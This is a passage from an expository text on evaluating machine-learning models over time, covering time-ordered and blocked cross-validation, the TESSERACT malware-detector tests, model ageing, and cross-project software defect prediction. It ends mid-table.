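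The inputs for a test record can be more recent, but only up to the moment of prediction. If one input is the number of bugs previously traced to the same file, the count for a change submitted on the tenth day of month 25 can include a bug reported the day before, but not one reported in month 27. An export from the bug tracker made in month 39 contains the total as of that month, so the company has to rebuild the earlier count from dated reports. Training labels must also reflect only what was known when the model was trained. If a change from month 5 wasn't linked to a bug until month 30, the month-25 model must still train on that change as clean.

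Small timing errors can change the prediction task. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a model meant to forecast one day ahead from summary statistics for the whole current day. Those statistics aren't complete until midnight, so people who work from nine to five would not get the forecast until the day it is meant to predict. TESSERACT, a framework for testing malware detectors, turns timing rules into formal constraints (see "How scores fall when tests respect time").

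### Holding out projects

So far, every test month contains changes from projects that are also in the training data. To measure how well the model would do on new projects, the company divides its 20 projects into five groups of four. At each of the 12 cutoffs, it trains five models, each on 16 projects, and tests each model on the four projects left out. These 60 models give one test result for each project in each month, from a model trained without any data from that project or from after the cutoff.

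The company can also test each model on the same month's changes in the 16 projects used to train it. The average difference between the two results shows how much worse the models perform on an unfamiliar project. Every project contributes to both results, so the difference does not arise merely because some projects are harder than others. Researchers have compared four time-aware configurations on defect data (see "Defect prediction across software projects").

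A split that holds out whole projects but ignores dates is an easier test than one that also respects dates. A model tested on one project's changes from month 10 could have trained on other projects' changes from month 30, after the whole company had adopted a new programming framework. Hewamalage and colleagues describe this kind of leakage between time series. When a shock such as COVID-19 affects every series, data from one series can reveal another's future values.

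The groups also have to be independent of each other. If two projects share much of their code, holding out only one of them leaves near-copies in the training data. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) checked for such a problem in satellite tracking data from 43 elk. Their model of which habitats the animals would use looked outstanding when they spread each animal's positions over all five folds, and notably worse when they kept each animal in one fold. Keeping animals with overlapping home ranges together made no further difference, so the individual animal was the right unit for grouping the data.

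### Blocked and ordinary cross-validation

Rolling evaluation never tests the model on the earliest records, which is a serious loss when data are scarce. Blocked cross-validation tests it on every record by cutting the history into contiguous blocks and holding out each block in turn. The team can also leave the records on either side of the test block out of training. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes a version that tests on a single observation t and trains on all the others except the l observations before t and the l after it.

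Holding out whole blocks of data removes the advantage a model gets when test points have close neighbours in the training data. Roberts and colleagues simulated species abundance on 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and found each model's true error by applying it to the other 99 landscapes. Random folds gave error estimates that were much too low, while blocked folds came much closer. The blocks had to be substantially larger than the distance over which the model's errors were correlated, about 10 cells. When the team instead tested one cell at a time and excluded nearby cells from training, excluding those within that distance was enough.

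Results on real data support the same conclusion. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) compares several ways of splitting records of a plant and a fish, using later data as the final test. Random splits overstated AUC by up to 0.16. Splitting the data into blocks as large as the range of spatial correlation removed most of this bias.

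Blocks can also make a test too hard. If one block contains every December, the model has to predict holiday-season changes without having seen any. Roberts and colleagues therefore recommend blocks no larger than necessary, unless the aim is to test extrapolation. They also accept random folds when a model will be used only for the period and groups it was trained on. Blocked cross-validation deals with correlation between neighbouring records, but it does not imitate deployment at the software company, because most of the models train on records from after the test block.

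Ordinary cross-validation can be valid on a time series when the model is purely autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each value only from the p values before it. The team turns the series into a table in which each row contains p consecutive values and the one that follows, then assigns the rows to folds at random. *A note on the validity of cross-validation* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that this is valid if the model's errors are uncorrelated. The model has then captured all the dependence between successive values, so only new noise remains in each row, and predicting a held-out value from the middle of the series is as hard as predicting the next value.

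The result holds only for stationary series, whose distribution does not change over time. It also fails when the model is too simple to capture the pattern, because neighbouring errors are then correlated and cross-validation underestimates the model's error. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend checking the errors for autocorrelation with the standard Ljung–Box test.

*A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (Lusompa, 2025) shows that some bias generally remains even when the errors are uncorrelated. The rows overlap, since a value held out as the answer in one row is an input in the next p rows, many of which are in the training set. Ordinary cross-validation is therefore best kept for short, stationary series, where a rolling evaluation would leave too little training data. The company's bug model is not autoregressive, so the exception does not apply to it.

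### Choosing a model before the test

The company also needs a validation set from before the cutoff to choose settings. For the month-25 model, the direct approach is to repeat the deployment schedule within the first 21 months. The company trains candidates on months 1 to 15, skips months 16 to 18 and compares the candidates on months 19 to 21. It then retrains the best one on all 21 months and tests it on month 25.

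Refitting is harder for neural networks, because developers commonly use the validation score to decide when to stop training. If the latest records are used for validation, the network never trains on them. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, examined how much this worsens predictions. They trained 11 kinds of model on each of the eight datasets in TabReD, a benchmark of timestamped records on subjects such as loan defaults, house prices and delivery times. They always tested on the latest records and varied only how they split the earlier ones into training and validation sets.

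Splitting those earlier records at random into training and validation sets gave better models than using the latest records for validation. On the later test set, performance improved by 2.17% on average, measured as a relative rise in AUC or a relative fall in prediction error. In experiments with three of the models, Cai and Ye traced the gain to two causes. Moving the training data closer to the test period, with the same validation and test sets, improved results by 1.62%. Choosing a validation set whose distance from the training data was more similar to the test set's distance added 0.59%.

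They then designed a chronological split that uses the oldest records for validation and trains on everything after them, up to the test period. The average gain was 2.18%, almost the same as for random validation, but the results varied less. The standard deviation across runs was 17% higher than with the original split, compared with 154% higher for random validation.

The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. In the experiment on training distance, all three models improved by 5 to 14% on house prices and by about 3% on predicting who would redeem a shopping offer. None gained more than 0.5% on any of the other six datasets, and all three got worse at predicting the weather. House prices and shopping offers are also the datasets that Cai and Ye single out for very uneven sampling over time. Validating on old data assumes that the data change about as much over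 a given interval in either direction, and uneven sampling breaks that assumption.

Label delay further limits the advice because the company cannot train right up to month 25, whichever records it uses for validation. Random validation is useful only for choosing a model. Its scores come from the same months as the training data, so the company should not report them as a forecast of later performance.

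### How the split changed results in operations data

Lyu and colleagues compared random and time-ordered splits on the Google jobs and on a year of sensor readings from about 41,000 hard disks at the storage company Backblaze. For the disks, their models predicted errors in the following week. With 70% of the data used for training, random splits gave an average AUC of 0.98 for the jobs and 0.99 for the disks, while time-ordered splits gave 0.94 and 0.91.

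To check whether the lower scores were too pessimistic, the researchers compared both kinds of score with results on later data. They set aside the second half of each dataset, then trained and validated models within the first half. For a neural network on the Google jobs, the validation score differed from the later result by an average of 0.045 AUC with random splits and 0.004 with time-ordered splits. For a random forest retrained on the whole first half of the disk data, the differences were 0.08 and 0.02. Across all models and split ratios, the ten least biased groups of estimates came from time-ordered splits.

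Lyu and colleagues suggest that random splits leak the later failure rate into training. For the disks, this rate fell from 0.19% to 0.02% over the year. The leak probably isn't the whole explanation, because a change in prevalence alone doesn't change a model's AUC. Overlapping records may matter more. The disk data contain over seven million samples, or about 170 per disk, but a year has only 52 non-overlapping weeks. Many samples from the same disk must therefore share several days of readings, and a random split puts some of these near-copies in both the training and test sets.

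### Counting periods and projects

The company's 12 test months contain about 12,000 changes, but they do not give it 12,000 independent pieces of evidence about future months. Changes made in the same month share deadlines, tools and staff. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true error rate from month to month, σ² the variance of a single result within a month, K the number of months and m the number of records in each. If months are independent, the variance of the average is

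τ²/K + σ²/(Km)

Adding records to each month reduces only the second term. Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of changes on average and τ is 3 percentage points. Treating all 12,000 changes as independent gives a standard error of 0.27 points. The formula gives 0.91 points, and a hundred times as many changes per month would lower it only to 0.87. A 95% interval based on the 12 monthly scores would extend about 2 points either way, and one based on three monthly scores would extend almost 8 points.

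Consecutive months also tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5 and halves with each further month, 12 months provide as much information as between four and five independent ones. The same reasoning applies to projects. In the elk study, scores varied much more between folds when each animal's data were kept in one fold, because random folds had hidden how much the animals differed. For a claim about new projects, the company has at most 20 observations, and testing the same projects for more months does not add any.

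Comparing two models within each month removes the variation that affects both equally, but the number of months still matters. If two models are equally good and months are independent, one of them will win at least 9 of 12 months about 15% of the time, and at least 10 about 4% of the time.

Repeating an experiment with the same time boundary shows how much the results depend on random choices in sampling and training, but it does not add more periods to compare. Lyu and colleagues ran each combination of model and split 100 times, but every run used the same boundary between the first half of the data and the second, so the comparison with later data rests on one pair of periods in each dataset.

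## How scores fall when tests respect time

By 2018, published machine-learning detectors for Android malware had reached F1 scores of up to 0.99. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested three of them under conditions closer to actual use. They sampled 129,728 apps dated 2014 to 2016 from AndroZoo, a public archive. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines had flagged it and as clean if none had, and they excluded apps flagged by one to three. About 10% of the sample was malware, which is within the range of estimates for Android apps in general (6 to 19%).

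Two of the detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin, use the same inputs, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. Drebin feeds them to a linear classifier and DeepDrebin to a neural network. The third detector, MaMaDroid, records which functions call which and classifies the resulting patterns with a random forest.

### Three constraints on a malware test

TESSERACT imposes three constraints:

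- All training apps must be older than all test apps.
- Within each test period, malware and clean apps must come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in actual use.

It matters that the malware and clean apps date from the same period because researchers often take them from different archives. If the malware is older, a detector can score well by recognising outdated system functions, without learning anything about malicious behaviour. The share of malware also matters because precision, and therefore F1, rises with it.

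| Test design, with 10% malware | Drebin F1 | MaMaDroid F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation over all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malware and clean apps from different dates | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Detecting apps from the past | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the design that trains on 2014 and tests on later years meets all three constraints, and it gives the lowest scores. Malware comes in families of closely related variants. Random folds put some members of almost every family in the training data, whereas a deployed detector has to classify malware from families that appeared after its training. Most of the drop in scores comes from malware that the detectors miss. Over the two test years, Drebin averaged about 0.75 precision but only 0.48 recall, and MaMaDroid averaged 0.20 recall.

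Part of the fall in scores between cross-validation and the realistic test may come from having less training data rather than from respecting time order. Cross-validation trains on nine tenths of the apps from all three years, while the realistic test trains on a single year.

An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the decline altogether. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test apps, Drebin had an F1 of 0.94 and MaMaDroid had 0.96 on the time-ordered test. A rule that calls every app malware would have an F1 of 0.95 on the same test set.

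### Area Under Time

To compare detectors over a whole test period, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate a score for each month and take the area under the resulting curve. For monthly scores f₁ to f_N, Area Under Time (AUT) is

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2, for k = 1 to N − 1

Suppose a detector's monthly F1 is 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, so AUT is 1.95/3 = 0.65.

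AUT is an average in which the first and last months count half as much as the others. It therefore measures the level of performance over the period and reflects the rate of decline only indirectly. A detector with an F1 of 0.65 every month would have the same AUT as the one in the example, as would a detector that improved from 0.5 to 0.8. AUT also depends on when the test stops, and would be 0.75 for the example detector if the test stopped after two months.

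Over the 24 test months, DeepDrebin had the highest AUT for F1 at 0.64, followed by Drebin at 0.58 and MaMaDroid at 0.32. The ranking was different in other tests. MaMaDroid had the highest F1 in the original papers, 0.99, but in a test where 86% of the apps were malware. In cross-validation with 10% malware, Drebin and DeepDrebin scored about the same. Drebin also did better than DeepDrebin in the first few months of the time-ordered test.

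DeepDrebin's lead did not last. For an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) added apps from 2017 and 2018, which brought the total to 259,230. They dropped MaMaDroid and again trained the other two detectors on 2014 only. Cross-validation gave F1 scores of 0.85 for Drebin and 0.84 for DeepDrebin, while AUT over the 48 test months was 0.50 and 0.49. The extended framework can also calculate AUT for shorter windows within the test period, such as single years:

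| Test year | Drebin AUT | DeepDrebin AUT |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

DeepDrebin was ahead only in 2016, so the apparent advantage of the neural network depended on where the original test period ended.

The longer dataset also changed the effect of taking malware and clean apps from different dates. This error raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 in the original dataset but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in the longer one. Kan and colleagues added case studies on Windows programs and PDF files, where they found less drift than in Android apps.

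### Random and time-ordered splits in later studies

Malware authors have a reason to change whatever detectors look for, so falls as large as those in *TESSERACT* may be unusual. Researchers have since made similar comparisons in related areas such as security patches (see "Vulnerability detection on unseen projects and later code") and on data where nobody is trying to evade the model. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (*Aeolus*, 2025) predict whether US flights will arrive late. Liu (*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, 2026) predicts clicks on online advertisements. Fahim, Huq and colleagues (*Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction*, 2026) predict which children in Bangladesh die before the age of five.

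| Task | AUC, random split | AUC, time-ordered test | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight delays, average of seven models | 0.639 | 0.582 | +0.057 |
| Ad clicks, first start date, one neural network | 0.757 | 0.743 | +0.014 |
| Ad clicks, second start date, same network | 0.757 | 0.756 | +0.001 |
| Child deaths, all survey rounds mixed | 0.775 | 0.730 | +0.046 |
| Child deaths, 2022 round only | 0.669 | 0.730 | −0.060 |

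The bias from a random split ranges from negligible to substantial, and in one case the model scored worse on the random split than on the time-ordered test. There is therefore no standard amount to subtract from a random-split score to forecast performance on later data. The reasons for the differences also vary by dataset.

The flight comparison covers only 1 to 15 June 2024, and the time-ordered test set is roughly the last three days. The relation between schedules, weather and delays can hardly have changed much in that time. A more likely explanation for the difference in scores is that flights on the same day share storms and knock-on delays. A random split lets a model learn from some of a day's flights that the day was bad, and apply this to the others. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to leakage of future information and take its consistency across models as a sign of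 shift in flight data generally. However, all seven models were tested on the same three days, so their agreement is not evidence about other periods. The difference also varied by model, from 0.023 to 0.094. TabulaRNN came second on the random split and sixth of seven on the time-ordered one.

Liu had 40 million ad impressions from ten days in October 2014. In his first run, he trained three models on five days of data and tested them on each of the next four days. In the second, he moved every date forward by a day. On the first test day of the first run, the random split overstated the AUC of all three models by about 0.014. On the first test day of the second run, it overstated the AUC of one model and understated that of the other two, all by less than 0.001. The amount of training data may explain some of this difference, because the random split supplied 20% more training records than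 the time-ordered split in the first run but only 1% more in the second. On the last two test days of the second run, however, the bias was still between 0.009 and 0.019.

Advertisers need accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking, because they multiply the predicted click probability by the value of a click to decide how much to bid. Liu measured expected calibration error by sorting predictions into 15 bins and averaging the gap between predicted and actual click rates. For logistic regression, the error was 0.0051 on the random split, compared with 0.0092 and 0.0097 on the first test day at the two start dates. The random split thus understated calibration error by almost half at both start dates, even though it barely affected AUC at the second. Repeated runs with different random seeds confirmed the finding for logistic regression at the first start date. For the two neural networks,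 the ratio of the two errors varied widely between runs, and in one run the random split gave the higher error.

Fahim and colleagues studied child mortality using four rounds of a national household survey, from 2011, 2014, 2017 and 2022, with 33,962 births and 1,290 deaths. In the time-ordered test, they trained on 2011 and 2014, used 2017 to choose the neural network's design and adjust its probabilities, and tested on 2022. The pooled random split mixed all the rounds. Even when they reduced its training set to the size used in the time-ordered test, the random split overstated AUC by 0.038.

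Most of the pooled model's higher score came from the children in its test set who were from earlier rounds. Fahim and colleagues compared the two models on the 2,387 children from 2022 who were in both test sets. The AUCs differed by only 0.006, well within chance, which suggests that seeing later rounds in training did little to raise the pooled model's score. Deaths in the earlier rounds seem to have been easier to predict, since random splits within 2011 and within 2014 gave AUCs of 0.768 and 0.753.

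Fahim and colleagues suggest that the score on the 2022-only split was low because the available inputs had become less informative by 2022 and the training set was smaller and narrower. Less informative inputs cannot explain why the score was lower than in the time-ordered test, which also used children from 2022. Chance is a better candidate, because the 2022-only test set was a random fifth of that round and contained just 71 deaths. On those same children, the time-ordered model's AUC was within 0.011 of the 2022-only model's, although its AUC on the whole round was 0.730, so that fifth was apparently harder to predict than average.

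The choice of split would still affect a health programme's plans. Suppose health workers visit the 10% of children with the highest predicted risk. The estimated number of visits for each child who would otherwise die is 5.6 with the pooled split, 7.6 with the time-ordered test and 11.0 with the 2022-only split. Part of the difference between 5.6 and 7.6 arises because 3.8% of the children in the pooled test set died, compared with 3.1% of those in the 2022 round. At the lower death rate, the pooled estimate would have been 6.9 visits if the model had found the same share of deaths.

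### Following a model as it ages

A single time-ordered split measures performance over one stretch of time after training. To follow performance as a model ages, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, ran a large number of simulated deployments. For each simulation, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it and tested the model on data from a random number of days later. They used four kinds of model (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) on 32 datasets, or 128 pairs of model and dataset. The measure was relative error:

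E_rel = mean squared error at the model's current age / mean squared error at training time

A value of 2 means the error has doubled. Vela and colleagues plotted the median and quartiles of this ratio against the model's age and reported that quality degraded in 91% of the 128 pairs.

The paper gives no rule for counting a pair as degraded, and sets no minimum size or duration for a rise in the median error. It also treats a growing spread of errors as degradation, even when the median stays reasonably low. The only threshold is E_rel < 2, which Vela and colleagues used for a separate chart of how often models stayed accurate on two of the datasets. The 91% may therefore include pairs whose error rose by a few per cent, and it does not show how many of the models needed retraining.

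The 91% figure also depends on which pairs Vela and colleagues selected. They kept only pairs with an R² between 0.7 and 0.9 at training time, reasoning that people deploy models that work well. But the same added error raises relative error more for such models. A model with an R² of 0.9 has a squared error equal to 10% of the variance in the outcome. If a change in the data adds error equal to another 10% of the variance, E_rel rises to 2. For a model with an R² of 0.3, the same addition raises E_rel only to 1.14. The researchers also excluded datasets with abrupt changes, which would probably have produced the clearest failures. These two choices affect the figure in opposite directions, so the share among models in general could be higher or lower than 91%. Records of models in use give more direct evidence (see "Clinical prediction models in use at hospitals").

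The 128 pairs are also far from independent. The 32 datasets cover delays at 15 US airports, prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient facilities of one hospital, and temperature and humidity in Basel. One turbulent period in the stock market could affect all 44 share-price pairs at once.

Trained and tested on the same periods of the same weather data, ridge regression stayed accurate for years, while a neural network began to fail after about one year. This suggests that some models are much more sensitive than others to the same change in the data, and that the change may be invisible in a plot of the outcome over time. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. That conclusion is too strong, because a finished model does not change, so its expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and labels does.

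A model's age can also be a poor guide to its performance. For several pairs, the error rose and fell in a yearly cycle, even where the original data had no visible seasons. In one example, the error of a neural network trained on three months of weather data had a stronger cycle and higher peaks than that of the same network trained on a full year. Liu's click models did not get steadily worse with age either. For logistic regression at the first start date, average calibration error on the four test days was 0.0091, 0.0116, 0.0082 and 0.0057, so the model was best calibrated on the day furthest from its training data.

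*Drift Happens* compares how quickly different kinds of neural network lose accuracy on three tasks: telling male from female pupils in American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, predicting star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, and sorting scientific preprints into seven subject categories. The researchers trained a series of models, each on all data up to a given period, and tested every model on every period. They define decay as the average score on the latest training period minus the average score on later periods, with the sign reversed for error measures.

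On the portraits, the most accurate networks lost accuracy fastest. A medium-sized convolutional network, which detects local patterns wherever they occur in an image, classified 92.8% of portraits from the latest training period correctly and lost 13.9 points on later ones. A small network without this built-in structure started at 69.3% and lost 7.1 points. The paper's explanation is that convolutional networks pick up details, such as hairstyles, that separate the sexes very well in one era but change the most over time.

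Although the small network's accuracy decayed more slowly, the convolutional network was still more accurate on later portraits, getting about 79% right compared with about 62%. It lost this lead only over the longest gaps, where all the models approached chance. A model that starts out less accurate also has less accuracy to lose. Guessing gets 50% of portraits right, so the convolutional network lost 32% of its initial advantage over guessing and the small network lost 37%.

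The Amazon reviews gave a similar result. Recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, had the lowest error on the latest training period, but their error then rose the most, by up to 0.128. Their error on later reviews, about 0.82, was still slightly below that of networks that did not use word order. On the preprints, the networks trained for the task had almost equal AUCs, between 0.972 and 0.981, and all of these AUCs fell by about 0.03.

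The results may understate the decay on the two text tasks. All the networks trained for these tasks take their inputs from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. A classifier trained on preprints up to 2005 therefore benefits from a representation that includes later vocabulary. The paper gives RoBERTa's prior exposure to the vocabulary as one reason the preprint scores fell so little.

### Harder data or an outdated model

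A falling curve can mean that the model has become outdated or that the later cases are harder for any model. In the tests by Kan and colleagues, the AUT of the Drebin detector trained on apps from 2014 fell to 0.31 in months 25 to 27, recovered to 0.55 in months 43 to 45 and dropped to 0.14 in the last three months. Nobody had retrained the detector, so the recovery must have come from a change in the apps, which could also partly explain the falls.

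The measure of decay in *Drift Happens* combines the effect of models going out of date with the effect of the task getting harder. Suppose freshly trained models score 90% in period 1, 80% in period 2 and 70% in period 3 because the task is getting harder, and older models do as well as fresh ones. The models average 80% when each is tested on the latest period in its training data. On later periods, the model trained through period 1 scores 80% and 70%, and the model trained through period 2 scores 70%, for an average of 73.3%. Decay is therefore 6.7 points, even though no model is out of date.

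Retraining on current data separates the two effects. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy on period τ of a model trained at time t. The fall in accuracy between training and a later period τ splits into two differences:

A(t, t) − A(t, τ) = [A(t, t) − A(τ, τ)] + [A(τ, τ) − A(t, τ)]

The difference A(t, t) − A(τ, τ) measures how much harder the later period is, even for a model trained on it. The difference A(τ, τ) − A(t, τ) measures the accuracy the old model loses by being out of date, which retraining could recover.

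*Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) uses a ratio for the same purpose. The ratio is an old model's average accuracy over several later periods divided by the average accuracy of models retrained on each of those periods. On the same portraits, one model trained around 1970 had an accuracy of about 99% on those from its training period and 77% on later ones. Its ratio was about 90%, so retrained models would have averaged about 86% on the later portraits. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 were due to harder portraits and 9 to an outdated model. When Iovine and colleagues plotted the portraits by visual similarity, those of male and female pupils formed clearly separate groups in the decade from 1955 but overlapped more and more in later decades.

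The ratio is more useful for diagnosis than for choosing a model. On satellite images of land use, a method called Synaptic Intelligence had a ratio of 80.1%, compared with 75.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on later images, at 27.1% against 26.8%. A method can have a high ratio because it learns little from new data, which lowers the score its old models are compared with, so even a rule that always gives the same answer has a ratio of 100%.

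Problems with retraining or testing can also distort the comparison. If a period has few records, the retrained model will be weak, and the old model will seem less outdated than it is. If the test records have near-copies in the retraining data, the retrained model will score too high, and the old model will seem more outdated than it is.

In the malware study, Pendlebury and colleagues also retrained the detectors every month on all the apps seen so far. Drebin's AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.82 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.68. The test months were the same, so differences in the apps' difficulty cannot explain the gains. Retraining therefore closed most of the gap between cross-validation and the realistic test, though some of the gain may have come from the larger training sets. A security company would probably gain less, because the retraining needed labels for 71,988 apps and assumed they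 were available at once, whereas antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. The researchers also tried labelling only the 1% of apps about which the detector was least certain each month, 709 in all. This raised Drebin's AUT to 0.71, more than half of the gain from full retraining.

Retraining on more data does not always help. Xu and colleagues predicted flight delays in September and October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Models trained only on July and August had AUCs 0.010 to 0.023 higher than models trained on March to August, which included the worst months of disruption.

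Correcting a model with very recent data can also make its calibration worse. Liu adjusted the click probabilities for each test day using data from the six hours before the test period. This made calibration worse in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the random seed. For most test days, those six hours were the previous evening, when the model's errors could be in the opposite direction from its errors over the following day. Using the previous 12 hours made calibration worse in only 3 to 5 of 36 cases. A small sample spread over the same 12 hours worked almost as well, so the range of hours mattered more than the number of records.

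## Defect prediction across software projects

Malware detectors and flight-delay models receive new data from a familiar source, but teams also want to use software defect models on projects that supplied no training data. A defect model predicts which parts of a program contain bugs, so that developers can review and test those parts first. A part may be a single code change, as at the software company in the earlier example, a file, or a class (a unit of object-oriented code). The inputs are measurements of the code, such as its length and number of branches, and of how it was developed, such as how many lines developers recently changed (its churn) and how many people edited it.

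A new project has no bug records to use as training labels, and an older one may have few or unreliable records. Cross-project prediction instead trains the model on data from other projects.

### Two browsers and 622 predictions

In *Cross-project defect prediction* (2009), Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues ran 622 cross-project predictions with data from 12 systems. These included the web browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer, several parts of Windows, and the open-source web server Tomcat. Some systems had data for several releases or at more than one level of detail, which made 28 datasets in total. The researchers counted a prediction as successful if its precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. According to Zimmermann's slides on the study, 21 of the 622 predictions (3.4%) succeeded.

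Prediction between the two browsers worked well in only one direction. A model trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective parts of Internet Explorer, with a precision of 0.76. A model trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of the defective parts of Firefox, with a precision of 0.54. The browsers' similarity of purpose cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

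The difference in churn, the amount of code changed, may explain why the model trained on Internet Explorer had a recall of only 0.04 on Firefox. Internet Explorer had 2.2 million lines of churn in a program of 2.3 million lines, while Firefox's churn was 20 to 30% of its size. The models used churn relative to size as an input. If the model linked defects only to churn that was high by Internet Explorer's standards, it would flag very little of Firefox.

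Zimmermann and colleagues also tested which similarities between projects were associated with better predictions, running 375 significance tests and correcting for multiple comparisons. Predictions between projects in the same domain had higher accuracy, but precision and recall did not differ significantly. When both projects used code reviews, precision and recall were higher but accuracy was lower. No factor was associated with significantly higher values of all three measures.

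The 3.4% success rate depends heavily on the threshold. The successful Firefox model would have failed at a threshold of 0.80. Zimmermann also lists six models from a 2008 study that predicted defects within a single project. Only two of them had both precision and recall above 0.75, so the other four would have failed the same test.

A fixed threshold for precision is also much harder to reach when few files are defective. If half of all files are defective, the formula for precision given earlier shows that a model with a recall of 0.75 can wrongly flag 25% of clean files and still reach a precision of 0.75. If a tenth are defective, it can wrongly flag only 2.8%. If more than three quarters are defective, a rule that flags every file counts as a success.

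The 622 results are not independent either, since 13 of the 23 releases belong to three systems. The 3.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often cross-project prediction works in general. But the Internet Explorer model's failure on Firefox does not depend on the threshold, because a recall of 0.04 is too low for any practical use.

### Making other projects' data fit

One remedy is to train only on records that resemble those in the new project. In 2009, Turhan and colleagues proposed a filter that takes each file in the new project and finds the files in other projects with the most similar measurements. The model then trains on those files. Like importance weighting, this addresses covariate shift. Avelino, Junior and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-stage Dynamic Selection for Cross-Project Defect Prediction* that such methods may discard useful data and raise many false alarms.

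A 2012 method, which later benchmarks call Ma12, keeps every record but weights it by how many of its p measurements lie within the range found in the new project. A record with s measurements in range gets a weight of s/(p − s + 1)². With 20 measurements, the weight is 20 if all are in range, 2 if 18 are, and 0.08 if 10 are.

Rescaling adjusts the measurements instead of selecting records. Watanabe08 (2008) multiplies each measurement in the new project by the training project's average and divides it by the new project's average. Suppose a model trained on Internet Explorer is applied to Firefox, and developers changed 90% of the lines in an average Internet Explorer file but 25% in an average Firefox file. A Firefox file with 50% of its lines changed gets a rescaled value of 0.50 × 0.90/0.25 = 1.80, so the model treats it like an Internet Explorer file with twice the average share of changed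 lines. CamargoCruz09 (2009) uses a similar method with logarithms and medians.

Rescaling assumes that a file's risk depends on how it compares with the rest of its project. If Firefox had fewer bugs because its code changed less, rescaling would hide that difference and the model would flag too many files. Rescaling also needs measurements from enough of the new project to calculate an average.

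A third approach is to pool many projects, so that the peculiarities of any one of them matter less. One model can train on all their records together, or several models can vote. Avelino and colleagues train a pool of 10 to 100 classifiers and choose which ones vote on each new file. Their method finds similar files in a set of validation projects and uses the classifiers that did well on those files. It needs no data from the new project beyond the file itself.

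All these methods can fail when the same measurements are associated with different defect risks in different projects. For example, high code churn may come from hurried repairs in one project and routine clean-up in another.

### Benchmarks and the rule that flags everything

Published methods were hard to compare because researchers had tested them on different data. For a 2018 benchmark, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski therefore replicated 24 of them on five public collections of defect data. They ranked the methods by F1, AUC, the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between predicted and actual labels) and the G-measure (the harmonic mean of recall and the share of clean code left unflagged). CamargoCruz09 and Watanabe08 were among the best. According to Avelino and colleagues' summary of the benchmark, many methods were not significantly better than trivial predictors.

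A trivial predictor can score as well as published methods. *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models* (Bangash, Sahar and colleagues, 2019) later re-ran five of the benchmark's methods on dated releases of 14 open-source Java projects. Under ordinary cross-validation, four methods had an F1 of about 0.39 and the fifth, Nam15, had 0.49. A rule that labels every class defective has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of defective classes, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). This averages 0.49 over the 43 releases that the paper lists, which matches Nam15 and is clearly higher than the other four methods.

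The rule is useless for deciding what to review first, and its AUC is only 0.5. Nam15 reached 0.64, so its predictions contained some information about which classes were riskier. It was designed for unlabelled data and assigns its own labels by counting how many of a class's measurements are above the median. The most successful of the five methods thus relied on a rough assumption that large and complex code is riskier, rather than on bug records from other projects.

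Whether a prediction saves money depends on the cost of a missed bug. Suppose 20 of 100 files are defective, and a model flags 20 files, 10 of them defective. Following the model means 20 reviews and 10 missed bugs, while reviewing everything takes 100 reviews. Reviewing everything is cheaper if a missed bug costs more than eight reviews. Herbold compared 26 methods by cost in a separate 2018 benchmark and found that treating all code as defective was better on average than using the predictions.

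### Time travel

Bangash and colleagues use the term "time travel" for training a model on knowledge from after the time of prediction. Training on a 2010 release to predict defects in a 2009 release is time travel, even if the releases belong to different projects. With one release each from 2008, 2009 and 2010, there are six ways to train on one and test on another, and three of them involve time travel.

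To avoid it, Bangash and colleagues sorted the releases, which date from November 1999 to February 2009, into six-month periods and ran a rolling-origin evaluation over every possible cutoff. They used four configurations, where K is a number of periods that they also varied:

| Configuration | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant–constant | Last K periods | Next K periods |
| Increasing–constant | All earlier periods | Next K periods |
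| Constant–increasing | Last K periods | All later periods |
| Increasing–increasing | All earlier periods | All later periods |

In every configuration, they skipped the first period after the cutoff so that bugs in the training releases had time to appear. They also held out whole projects. Some time travel may remain, because the data do not record when developers reported or fixed each bug. A training label could therefore reflect a bug found after the test release.

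| Method | F1, ordinary | F1, time-aware | AUC, ordinary | AUC, time-aware | Rank, ordinary | Ranks in the four configurations |
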